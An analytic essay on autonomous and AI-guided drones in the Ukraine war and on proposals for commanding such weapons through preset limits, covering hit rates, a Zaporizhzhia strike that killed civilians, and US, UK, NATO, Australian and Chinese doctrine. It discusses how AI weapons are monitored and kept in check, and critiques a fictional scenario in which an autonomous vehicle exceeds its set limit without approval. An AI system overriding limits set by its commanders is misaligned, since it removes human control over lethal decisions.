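Nobody seems to have published a full count for any of these drones. In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) put the AI-guided share of Ukraine's drones at about 0.5%, with an estimated goal of half of that year's purchases. It is unclear whether Ukraine met the goal, but guidance onto a chosen target has spread. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment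 and a former pilot, says that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones have this guidance. His example is the Hornet, which can lose its satellite link when it dives steeply.

Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots fly the drones most of the way to the target by hand and that software steers only the last stretch. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise finds that drones still need significant pilot involvement.

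A drone that loses contact can navigate by using a camera to compare the ground below with stored satellite images. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases, and when some lost their signal, they followed programmed routes and hit the targets that planners had assigned. Russia has fitted a similar navigation system to its Geran long-range attack drones, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser quoted in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Image-based navigation raises few new questions about human judgment when the target is fixed, because a person still chooses the target. The same is true of cruise missiles, which have compared terrain with stored maps for decades.

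### Hit rates

Estimates of how much terminal guidance helps vary mainly in how bad they take unaided drones to be:

*drones needed per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate*

| Estimate | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it | Drones per hit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5–10, then about 1.3–1.4 |
| War Room, October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% | 2–3.3, then about 1.3 |

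The CSIS figures quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* come from a report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, which wants foreign backing for its drone industry. She also reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this is much the same estimate in another form. The gain is far smaller in the figures from War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication with less obvious interest in the result. Neither estimate appears to rest on a controlled trial. Both could be roughly right for different places, since unaided drones do worst where jamming is heaviest.

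A hit rate also doesn't show whether the drone was following the right object. Volkov, a source quoted by CEPA, warns that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check the target lock. They can do that only while they are still receiving video from the drone.

### An assault without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only uncrewed machines. Some ground robots carried machine guns, others laid or cleared mines, and small drones watched and attacked from above. The brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said the attack involved dozens of machines on a small stretch of front.

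No infantry had to advance under fire, but people ran the whole attack. Operators drove the robots and flew the drones remotely, so they were not working as battle managers. Others planned the sequence so that, for example, a gun robot did not reach a minefield before the robot clearing it. If each operator handled one machine, the attack needed dozens of operators, plus the people planning it and watching the video.

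Ground robots have since become far more common. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). That total includes carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, so it is a poor measure of how much robots are used in combat. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the machines as remote-controlled or semi-autonomous.

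Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, wants an assault without infantry within a year, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. Khartiia had already carried out such an attack, so he presumably wants one that ordinary units can repeat. Livingstone notes that the work shown in Fedorov's promotional video is still too complicated for Ukraine's current robots.

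### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises evidence that The New York Times gathered from Ukrainian officials and investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The wreckage contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also found stored images of the terrain, and code that they said showed which types of target the drone could recognise.

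A missing antenna means that nobody could have supervised the final approach, but not that the drone picked its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence, though it comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

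Headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) may also overstate how much the software decided. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was supposed to recognise a propane tank and hit it. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the station. Whoever chose a petrol station in a city as the target had already put civilians in danger. If the tanks at one station count as a "specific target group", the drone might even be semi-autonomous under the American directive. That classification would change if the drone could attack any tank it recognised on the way.

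The technology is probably past its first trials. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that these drones might evade early warning from conventional detectors. Radio detectors cannot find a drone that transmits nothing, so Russia has a reason to fly drones without a link even where nobody is jamming it. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes Russia's general method as testing AI tools in combat and then spreading the ones that work.

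CSIS nevertheless judged in June 2026 that no country had fielded a drone that could be given a goal and do the rest itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. It thought Russia had come closest with another drone, the V2U. Russia does not appear to have said publicly what human approval, if any, it requires for such weapons.

### What Ukraine permits

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article in the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The same article says that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine bans AI from the final stage altogether. This is hard to believe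 because Ukrainian forces openly use software for that stage.

Even the milder rule is hard to follow literally, because nobody can verify anything if the link fails in the final stage. In practice, the operator has to check the target when marking it. This fits Zhluktenko's account, in which the operator makes the final choice of target and the software recognises it, follows it and steers the drone.

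LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that Khartiia uses the Bumblebee, an American drone that can work with or without a pilot and uses AI to pick out a specific target. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is using Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI that selects targets by itself. He was defense minister until July, so he was well placed to know about the tests. He also argues that Ukraine should get ahead in developing autonomous weapons before regulating them, according to Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son* (2026). On regulation, however, he no longer speaks for the government, and he now has a robotics initiative to promote, as Farrell (2026) explains in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*.

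Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that in mid-2024 ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to a human and orders to attack whatever they found. He said operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The government has not confirmed the attack, and UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence. He would know how such a test worked, but he has an interest in making the technology look capable.

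### Supervision before launch

A commander who can't see or recall a drone can still decide where it may search, for how long, what it may attack and what it does if it loses contact. Area and time matter because they limit how many harmless things the drone will come across:

*expected look-alikes = look-alikes entering the area per hour × hours of search*

Suppose a drone is hunting military trucks over four square kilometres, and a civilian van that its software would mistake for one enters the area every two hours on average. The drone would encounter an average of 0.5 vans in an hour-long search and 0.08 in a ten-minute search. If traffic is spread evenly and the commander also cuts the area to one square kilometre, the ten-minute figure falls to 0.02, or one van in 48 flights. These limits also reduce the number of real trucks the drone will find, and the estimate is only as accurate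 as the commander's knowledge of the traffic. An Aegis captain writing a firing rule faces the same uncertainty but can turn a key to stop the system from firing if something looks wrong.

The setting for lost contact determines who picks the target:

| If the link fails, the drone | Who picks the target | Effect of enemy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or crashes | Nobody, because the attack ends | Stops the attack |
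| Continues to the marked target | The operator | Removes her power to stop it |
| Looks for a target itself | The software | Hands the choice to the software |

The last setting, which the 2012 American directive ruled out for semi-autonomous drones, is the most troubling because enemy jamming determines when a human stops choosing targets. Continuing to a marked target is easier to defend, at least if the remaining flight takes a few seconds and the operator has properly checked what is around the target.

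Mykyta Rozhkov, of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, says that autonomous functions also allow one operator to control more drones, which helps Ukraine offset Russia's greater numbers. An army could therefore keep using these functions even if jamming never cut the link between drone and operator.

Lost contact also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators can't easily check whether an attack was lawful. A drone could record what its camera saw, but an attack drone usually destroys its recorder. Kokhanovskyy says his side sent another drone to look. Without such a check, a commander may never find out that the settings were wrong.

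### Interceptors

Ukraine has the strongest reasons to automate its defence against other drones. Its prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type attack drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). These drones are faster and harder to intercept than the older propeller-driven ones. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in early December that Ukraine was shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, 1,300 of 6,500 would get through.

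Interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles, account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet that promotes Ukraine's cause. It also reports success rates as high as 95% with AI assistance, which is a best case. The ministry says it has technology to automate up to 95% of the interception process, with the operator only designating the target. That figure measures how much of the work the software does, not how often interceptions succeed.

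Merops, an American system used in Ukraine, launches a small interceptor that can still find and close in on an attacking drone if jamming cuts the interceptor's communications. NATO forces tried it in Poland in November 2025. Blaze, a Latvian interceptor, uses software to detect and follow the target, but a human decides whether to attack.

Mistakes by an interceptor will usually do less harm than mistakes by a drone that targets people or trucks. The drones it is meant to hit have nobody aboard, and there are fewer harmless aircraft to confuse with them because Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022. If the interceptor hits a friendly drone, the army loses a machine. A drone that targets soldiers may encounter a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The law protects both, and a uniform alone doesn't distinguish them from soldiers who are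 still fighting.

That makes the ministry's reported rule rather odd, since it requires human verification during interception, when software is least likely to kill the wrong person. The rule makes more sense when Ukrainian pilots are in the sky. Ukraine also uses crewed planes and helicopters to shoot down drones, and an interceptor that can't distinguish them from its targets could hit them, as Patriot missiles hit allied aircraft in 2003. Commanders can reduce that danger by telling pilots where the interceptors operate and keeping crewed aircraft out of that area.

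## Proposals for commanding machines through preset limits

Ukrainian commanders set limits before launch partly because jamming leaves them little choice. Isaac Flanagan and David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, want Western armies to adopt the practice deliberately. They argue for this in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that the website QOSHE reproduces.

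Petraeus and Flanagan argue that an enemy who can jam the radio link can stop any weapon that has to wait for approval. They also expect autonomous machines to work in formations the size of a platoon or even a battalion, coordinating attacks faster than people can follow. They conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Under their proposal, a commander would make most of her decisions before the machines leave. Her orders would list permitted and prohibited actions, boundaries, time limits, types of target, and the conditions for asking a human or aborting. They would also cover lost contact and unforeseen situations. Once the mission starts, she could redirect or stop the machines as long as the link works.

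Some of the evidence supports these proposals. After the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, the need to wait for approval of every shot largely sidelined Patriot. But in their main example of success, the Khartiia Brigade's assault near Kharkiv, people controlled every machine, and by the proposals' own account the brigade lost no machines to Russian jamming. They also put the number of drones that can find and strike targets on their own in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones. The claim that waiting for approval means losing is therefore mostly a forecast. It is most convincing for targets that appear for less time than an approval takes, and for places where the link to the operator is usually down.

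Petraeus and Flanagan would keep some judgments for people in every kind of war, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves political aims. They warn that two sides' autonomous systems could respond to each other's attacks and escalate within minutes to an exchange that no commander intended. Each strike in such an exchange could be within its preset limits, so a commander who wants to keep the decision to escalate also needs a limit on the total number of strikes, such as a halt after ten.

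### The corridor and the school

In their example, a commander authorises autonomous systems to strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Suppose the systems are drones and the commander wants to keep tanks from reaching a bridge without harming patients or pupils. The four situations below are invented.

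| Situation | What the drone does under the rule | What the commander would want |
|---|---|---|
| A tank is moving along an open road, two kilometres from any hospital or school | Attacks | The same |
| A tank is passing 300 metres from a school, and the link works | Asks an operator, who looks at the school and decides | The same, if the operator answers in time |
| A tank is passing 300 metres from a school, and the enemy has jammed the link | Holds fire | It depends on whether there are children in the school and how close the tank is to the bridge |
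| A tank is passing 100 metres from a house that became a clinic last week and is not on the drone's map | Attacks without asking | To be asked first |

When the link is down, the rule errs towards caution by barring the drone from attacking a tank within 500 metres of the school. The delay is often short. A tank driving past the school gate at 10 metres a second crosses the restricted area in 100 seconds, and the drone can attack it after that. But if the tank stops beside the school, the drone can't attack it until the link returns. An enemy who worked out the rule could park tanks next to schools and jam the link, even though using a school as a shield is unlawful.

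The unmapped clinic is more dangerous, because the rule permits the attack and nothing prompts the drone to request approval. The commander's map has the same weakness as the American database that still listed the school at Minab as a military target. The word "moving" creates another gap. It presumably keeps drones from being wasted on wrecks, but it also stops them from attacking a tank that has halted to fire at the bridge. The rule would also let them attack an armoured ambulance driving through the corridor, although the law protects medical vehicles. The commander can fix each of these gaps, but only after somebody has thought of it.

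The rule also depends on the drone having an accurate estimate of its position. If jammed satellite signals put that estimate off by 250 metres, a tank 400 metres from a school may appear to be 650 metres from the school.

How much human approval the rule demands depends on the place. The circle around each hospital or school covers about 0.79 square kilometres. Suppose that the corridor is 20 kilometres long and one kilometre wide, and that the circles lie inside it without overlapping:

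*share of the corridor that needs confirmation = number of sites × 0.79 ÷ 20*

With five sites, about 20% of the corridor requires human confirmation, and with twenty, about 79% does. The rule therefore becomes stricter in towns, where most of the civilians are, without anyone rewriting it. But most attacks in a town would then have to wait for approval, and Petraeus and Flanagan expect such waits to lose battles. If the enemy jammed the link there, the drones could hardly attack.

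### When nobody answers

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) reads Directive 3000.09 to mean that a weapon that loses contact and can't finish its mission within its limits must get new guidance from a person, return to base or destroy itself. He reads it as barring the weapon from carrying on under the commander's broader intent. Deveraux considers this an extra burden for units with poor communications, but this reading settles what the drone beside the school should do.

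*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving machines more freedom. It would make human command the goal instead of meaningful human control, which it defines as direct oversight with the power to intervene. The commander would set the purpose and the limits, and the machine would work out how to achieve the purpose.

In one fictional scenario, a soldier is badly wounded and enemy missiles make an air evacuation too risky, so the commander sends him to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes and she chooses a partly covered one. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour adds 7%, so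 the vehicle asks her for guidance. The message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve that limit's purpose. On an hour-long journey, the limit would be three minutes and the detour just over four. A human driver would probably have done the same, and few commanders would want the vehicle to wait at the tree with a dying soldier.

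The decision in this example is easier than most decisions about weapons. If the commander had disliked the detour, she would have lost a few minutes and could have given another order. A drone applying the same reasoning beside a school would put its purpose of stopping the tank first, and fire. The commander could approve the strike afterwards but not undo it. Hepworth and colleagues intend their framework for all military uses of AI, including weapons. It would therefore need to separate limits a machine may relax, such as journey time, from those it may not, such as who must approve a target.

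### Orders without shared understanding

Mission command lets a subordinate depart from an order because she understands its purpose. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker rated how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues rated six of those principles again and reached a more favourable view.

| Principle | Applies to machines? (Bunker's rating, 2020) | Revised rating, 2026 |
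|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some cases | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In some cases | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some cases | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some cases | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The higher ratings are based on the scenario, in which the vehicle interprets its orders sensibly because Hepworth and colleagues wrote it that way. The scenario illustrates how mission command might work with a machine, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle could behave this way. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Even the rating for risk acceptance, on which everyone agrees, is doubtful, because software can calculate the risk of a route, but the commander accepts that risk and the wounded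 soldier bears it.

Officers often check that a subordinate has understood an order by asking for a back brief, in which she explains the order and her plan. The vehicle in the scenario also gives one, confirming its mission, route and main constraints. This shows that it received the order, but not what it would do about a clinic that nobody mentioned. A better check would be to run the software through hundreds of cases in which an order conflicts with its purpose, and compare its choices with those of experienced officers. A capable image model may well detect stretchers outside a house and classify the house as a clinic. Testers could measure how often it does so at night or through smoke without deciding whether it understands anything.

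Even good inference is risky if it can loosen limits as well as tighten them. Software that infers what the commander wanted might hold fire at an unmapped clinic, but it could also open fire beside a school. A commander could let the software use inference to refuse an attack that the rules permit, but never to carry out one that they forbid. Some tanks would then get through, and some of them would kill her soldiers. The restriction would also give up much of what commanders value in mission command, which is that subordinates seize opportunities nobody foresaw. For lethal decisions, the restriction still seems worthwhile until tests like these exist.

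Michael (2020), an American Air Force major, is more optimistic in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He recommends mission command for these weapons because every American service already accepts the doctrine and it keeps the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. He sees trust, which takes time and shared experience to build, as the central problem. He cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered uncrewed aircraft riskier and less trustworthy than crewed ones. Troops with more experience with uncrewed aircraft were more likely to prefer them.

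Michael distinguishes weapons on a short tether, which work closely with a person, from weapons on a long tether, which work mostly alone. The person working with a short-tether weapon can interpret guidance that is not "easily programmable", but somebody has to program the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law into a long-tether weapon. This weakens his conclusion, because armies need mission command most when contact is poor, and that is when an autonomous weapon has no person nearby to interpret the order.

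### Intent as a weighting

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University in Washington say they think that asking a person to approve a strike at the end of the process comes too late. By then, they argue, software may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave that person little choice. The battle managers in DASH 2, who had some 300 plans for each problem, faced a similar situation. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes the software attractive. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply to every decision.

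They describe a machine's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, much as music is a mixture of low and high notes. The slow components rarely change, and include the commander's intent and policy constraints. The fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting turns each component up or down, like the equaliser on a stereo:

*S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*

Here *A(f)* is how strongly the machine would act at frequency *f* without guidance, *W(f)* is the weighting, and *S(f)* is the machine's resulting behaviour. A commander might give the slow components a weight of 1 and the fast ones a weight of 0.2, so that drones keep to their task instead of chasing every new contact.

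This suits preferences better than prohibitions. A commander who forbids attacks near schools wants none at all, not just an 80% lower chance of them. Speed is also a poor guide to importance. Breaking off an attack because a child has run into the road is a fast, local reaction that nobody would want to weaken. Annett and Giordano would let the weighting change with the context, but the software must then recognise the context, which was the difficulty with the clinic. Their article also uses *S(f)* for the machine's behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in a figure. The mathematics therefore looks more like an analogy than a design.

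In *Losing the Loop* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, Annett and Giordano make more concrete proposals. They call for mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation and for decision logs that auditors can examine. A checkpoint after the tenth strike would guard against runaway escalation more reliably than a weighting, because the software wouldn't have to recognise that the situation had changed.

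### Handlers and mahouts

Rules and weights do not settle who will notice when a machine starts to go wrong. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems as handlers treat military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but she learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than technical explanations. Handlers should therefore help train the machine and try to trick or break it, so that they know what mistakes it makes before it is used in war. In the field, an officer could order an attack, but the handler would decide whether it is safe and lawful to let the machine carry it out, and she would be responsible for what the machine does.

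Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A fault in one AI system can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Soldiers also grow attached to machines. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular program and loading it into a replaceable machine before each mission, so that the handler would keep the same partner if the machine were lost.

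A more basic difficulty is that a handler works with the same dog over time, whereas drone software changes often. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, and any update could make a handler's instincts unreliable without her knowing. A force that relied on handlers would have to update its software less often or give them time with each new version. Familiarity also comes from working closely with one system, whereas a battle manager may have dozens. If the link fails, she also loses the ability to refuse once the weapon has launched.

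*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares supervising an AI weapon to driving an elephant in battle. On some ancient battlefields, a driver called a mahout controlled the elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. The paper proposes that the AI's operators do the mahout's job and leave planning and tactics to others. They would monitor displays of the activity inside the weapon's neural network for unusual patterns, and switch to another model or turn the AI off if something seemed wrong. They would not approve shots. If jamming cut the link, a second AI that had learned by shadowing the operators would take over monitoring. A simpler program with fixed rules would withdraw the weapon if it behaved abnormally or went unsupervised for too long.

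The design is meant to handle surprises. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them among his elephants, which panicked and fled. An operator watching for unusual patterns might catch a modern equivalent, but would probably miss the unmapped clinic, because the drone correctly recognises a tank and attacks it, and its network may show nothing abnormal.

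The stand-in AI learned from its operators' past decisions, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the weapon it is watching. Feldman and colleagues add the program with fixed rules because they recognise that the stand-in could drift from its instructions. This program is the soundest part of the design, because it can enforce a time limit even if both AI systems have misjudged the situation.

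### Certifying the people

Deveraux concentrates on the people who send the weapon. He complains that the word "appropriate" occurs nearly two dozen times in the short Directive 3000.09 without telling commanders what they must do. He would define human judgment as a set of requirements to meet before launch, under four headings:

- **Certification:** Operators would earn a formal qualification through study and simulated missions.
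- **Authority:** Policy would state which level of command may release each weapon. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** Commanders would report and investigate unintended attacks, and the Pentagon might keep a database of them like its system for aviation safety.

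Two older weapons suggest why the size of the search area matters. In Iraq in 2003, the American army fired artillery shells whose submunitions each searched for vehicles within a circle about 150 metres across. They destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a flying submunition that could search a much wider area, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says officials feared it would attack the wrong things, especially as it searched a larger area or for longer.

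Deveraux's proposal would probably be the easiest of these to adopt, because armies already control artillery and scatterable mines in a similar way. But he wants policy to affirm that lawful planning by a certified staff satisfies the requirement for human judgment, and such a staff could complete the checklist using a ten-year-old map. Investigators might find the mistake after the strike, and a shared database would help the next staff avoid it. Requiring staff to record the age of the information behind each restriction would give them a chance to catch the mistake beforehand.

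### Drones before doctrine

American effort has gone mostly into buying machines. Petraeus and Flanagan write that the Pentagon's Replicator initiative promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered only hundreds, and that it focused on hardware and neglected how autonomous formations would fight.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, an increase of 24,000%, which implies roughly $230 million the year before. In a Hill article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), Petraeus and Flanagan replied that less than 2% of the money was for doctrine and integration, and that Congress should reserve at least 5% for doctrine, training and force design. Two per cent would be about $1.1 billion and 5% about $2.7 billion. Either amount would pay for many doctrine manuals, so the case for more money depends mainly on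 training. Petraeus and Flanagan recall that each Predator drone in Afghanistan and Iraq needed 150 people to support it, and that the Air Force took years to build the necessary training system.

On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities", presumably some of the powers the Army or Navy has to buy equipment and prepare forces. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. The Army has also created an autonomy command, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026).

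A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, gives Project Agincourt these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

The command needs legislation, but the memo notes that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

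None of these steps involves publishing a doctrine. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Project Agincourt's leaders plan to measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but by their measure a drone fielded quickly would count as a success even if nobody had decided what it should do near a school. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that weakening tests or carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption, because forces will use AI only as far as they trust it.

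The Pentagon does not appear to have published any joint doctrine for commanding autonomous formations. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March that none existed and that no major command had the task of writing it. However, Deveraux notes that Directive 3000.09 makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for developing joint concepts and doctrine for autonomous weapons.

Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, so a revision begun in December 2026 would be finished in March 2028 at the earliest, five months after the new command is due to open. The Army and Marine Corps wrote their 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which Petraeus helped to produce, in ten months. At that pace, the doctrine would be ready in October 2027. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest letting regional commanders publish provisional guidance sooner, for units to test and correct. The first version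 could be short, as long as it specifies what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

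## Human control in other countries' doctrine and at the United Nations

Britain already accepts limits set before launch as a form of human control. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a policy on military AI that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or just by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that requiring real-time supervision in every case could needlessly hamper British forces, for example when a ship has to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react.

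Four years earlier, the ministry's doctrine centre had published a concept note called *Human-Machine Teaming*. It argued that forces that combined people, robots and AI well would have the advantage in future wars. The note was a guide to designing future forces and did not specify how much commanders should delegate in a particular attack. The 2022 policy doesn't either, because the ministry wants to judge weapons case by case.

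The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the ministry's position as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners also use the phrase "meaningful human control", but "context-appropriate" lets the ministry decide what that means for each weapon.

Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook for AI, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees whether its AI work follows the ministry's ethical principles. If a drone's software turns out to be unfit for use, a named person can be asked why the organisation accepted it. But this officer works far from the battlefield. The commander still decides whether to attack a particular truck, and knowing who approved the software doesn't help her determine whether the truck is carrying water.

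### NATO and Australia

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". This wording covers responsibility better than control. An officer can be responsible for a strike she could not stop, so a NATO member could meet the responsibility requirement by recording whose operation it was.

Australia has not settled on a standard of its own. According to an article in The Cove, the defence department's March 2026 AI policy sets out principles but does not define what a commander must do when software recommends a target. The article illustrates the gap with a scene in which an ally's AI system recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94, based on 16 hours of work by analysts the Australian commander has never met. She has 90 seconds to authorise it, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise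 her. She asks him whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

The article proposes procedures that units could try now, including a second approver for riskier strikes and five questions for the legal officer. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This is the right question, and it would have helped at Minab. But with 30 seconds for all five questions, the officer has six seconds for each and can only confirm answers that somebody has already prepared. If nobody has checked the target independently, the correct answer is no, and the procedure works only if the commander then refuses the strike.

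For their 2021 study, Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian. Several officers were particularly concerned about the growing range, precision and speed of modern weapons, which is the usual military case for automating command. But Neads and colleagues argue that how an army uses a technology depends on what its officers believe about it as well as on what it can do. They point to the French army of 1940, whose tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, so they dismissed armoured manoeuvre and kept to a defensive strategy. An army could buy autonomous vehicles and then require a human to approve every move because its officers don't trust them. With so few interviews, the study can show the range of views in the Australian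 Army but not how common each one is.

### China

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into mechanised, informatised and "intelligentized" stages. The advantage in informatised warfare comes from collecting and sharing information through networks, while in intelligentized warfare it comes from using AI to interpret that information, plan and act faster than the enemy. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

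Chinese writers disagree about what people will do once combat becomes too fast for human thought. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing for the Center for a New American Security, is named after that point. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, expected people to hand most decisions to machines by then. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the military's science and technology commission, expected the most capable form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, which is closer to the Western idea of human-machine teaming.

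These are individual officers' forecasts in military journals, not orders. Other Chinese specialists are more cautious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found widespread concern about poor data, vulnerable networks and untrustworthy AI. The Communist Party also has reason to be wary of machines that act without orders, because it insists on its own control of the armed forces.

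At the United Nations, China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a 2022 working paper, it gave unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

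A highly autonomous weapon is acceptable as long as it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of war.

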